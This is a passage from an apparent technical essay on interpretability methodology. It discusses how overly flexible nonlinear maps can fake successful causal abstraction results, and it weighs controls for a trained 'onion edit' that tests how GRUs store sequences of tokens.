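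Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own state, so the map can recover the input from the state. After a swap, the inverse map receives a new combination of coordinates and can send it to any state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The swap then succeeds because of the map, not because of any variable the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of "extreme overfitting".

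A perfect map might exist but be impossible to learn from data, so they also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order in which the two names were repeated. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the maps were invertible neural networks.

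The maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random, untrained weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

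In another experiment, a small network learned to judge whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. The intermediate variables were much harder to find with rotations in the network's last layer than in its first. With nonlinear maps this difference disappeared, so the extra flexibility also erased information about where the network kept its variables.

The learned map stopped working when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization to new cases should be a crucial part of such tests. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss nonlinear codes, while researchers using unrestricted maps will find whatever they are looking for.

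Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. Linear maps fit two rival counting programs to the same recurrent networks, and later work on parasite features also found false connections with linear maps.

### How the theorem bears on the onion edit

The onion edit is nonlinear in the sense that it is equivalent to decoding two lists, swapping one token and adding the layers back together. But it is far from an unrestricted map, because for a given position and pair of tokens it adds the same vector to every state. It therefore cannot act as the lookup table behind the theorem, which matches an answer to the list the network has read.

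The edit also has few adjustable parameters, 34 per unit. Two are redundant, because adding the same vector to all the token vectors changes nothing, and a constant factor can move between a unit's token entries and its scale. That leaves 32 per unit, or 2,048 at width 64. The subspace search that failed on the same networks had about 2,600, of which 2,016 belonged to the rotation. A larger number of parameters therefore doesn't explain why the edit succeeded where the swaps failed.

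These numbers have to cover 9 × 30 × 29 = 7,830 combinations of position, old token and new token, each in a huge number of different lists. The form also forces the edits to be consistent in two ways that a lookup table need not be. Changing a to b and then b to c is the same as changing a to c, and changing b back to a restores the original state.

A skeptic can raise three good objections. The researchers chose the form after two other hypotheses had failed and they had looked at the gates, so they did not predict it in advance. Each unit's nine scales follow a curve with four adjustable parameters, which can fit many patterns. The edit also works on wide GRUs that have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not identify the code.

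Another concern is what the edit tests. In their paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues point out that a feature has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines its effect. In the onion edit, the researcher supplies the new value, whereas a subspace swap takes it from the state of a source run. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge for this reason that the learned token vectors are external to the GRU.

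This makes a false success through a parasite feature unlikely, because such a feature needs a direction that distinguishes the inputs, and the edit reads no such direction from the state. But the edit mainly tests how the decoder responds, and only indirectly tests what the state contains. If subtracting the old token's vector works for all 30 tokens and in most lists, the state probably contains something close to that vector.

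### Controls for a trained edit

Csordás and colleagues ran two controls that address these doubts. Restricting the scales to equal steps made most edits fail, and GRUs of the same width trained without feedback were much harder to edit, even though the edit had as many adjustable numbers. The edit's success therefore depends on the network as well as on the edit's flexibility. The probes add independent support because they do not use the edit.

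The paper does not report several other controls that would make the case stronger.

After the results on Pythia, an untrained network is the obvious control, but a completely untrained GRU would be too easy a test. It cannot repeat a list, and training an edit with 2,048 numbers would hardly change that. A harder test would freeze an untrained encoder and train only a decoder to read its states. With update gates near 0.5, such an encoder already weights tokens by powers of 0.5, with the largest weight on the newest. If the edit worked there, the exponential scales could come from the GRU's equations rather than from training.

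To test whether the scale formula is more than a flexible fit, a researcher could train the edit on positions 1 to 7 and test it on positions 8 and 9. In an onion code, the token vectors are the same at every position and the scales continue along the same curve, so the edit should still work reasonably well. In a code with separate slots, the edit should fail because the units for positions 8 and 9 would have played no part in training. The test could distinguish the two codes, which ordinary accuracy does not do in wide networks.

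A milder version would leave out particular combinations of token and position. McCoy and colleagues did this with language models. They fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject.

Scrambling the labels would test the claim that a token has one direction at all positions. Before training the edit, the researcher would rename the tokens differently at each position, so that "a" means a in first place but k in second. One vector per name could then no longer describe an onion code, so the edit should fail. The edit could still work in a network with separate slots, because each slot has its own units and the edit could learn different names for each.

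Researchers could vary the edit's complexity instead of fixing it. Those who train probes have long had to choose between simple probes that may miss information and complex ones that may memorize it, so they measure how much a probe can memorize or plot its accuracy against its complexity. Momeni and colleagues came close to such a plot for the LSTM when they compared edits with different numbers of shared scale vectors. On the GRUs, a steep rise in accuracy followed by a plateau would suggest that the simple formula captures most of the code.

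One could also compare the edited state with the state the GRU would reach if it read the new list itself. The published score measures only whether the output was right, and a decoder can give the right output from a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. Finding that the two states are close would largely remove this concern.

A researcher could also test additivity without training an edit. The lists c, b, d and c, a, d differ only in their second token. In an additive code, subtracting the first list's state from the second's gives the change from b to a in second place. Adding that difference to the state for k, b, f should make the GRU output k, a, f. Zhang and McCoy did something similar with their recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists. They added and subtracted whole states, and the real state nearest to the result belonged to the correct list 99.2% of the time.

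This test would work equally well if the tokens were stored in separate subspaces, so it could not establish an onion code. But in a 64-unit GRU with feedback, where linear probes and subspace swaps fail, it would show, without using any learned vectors, whether the tokens' contributions are additive.
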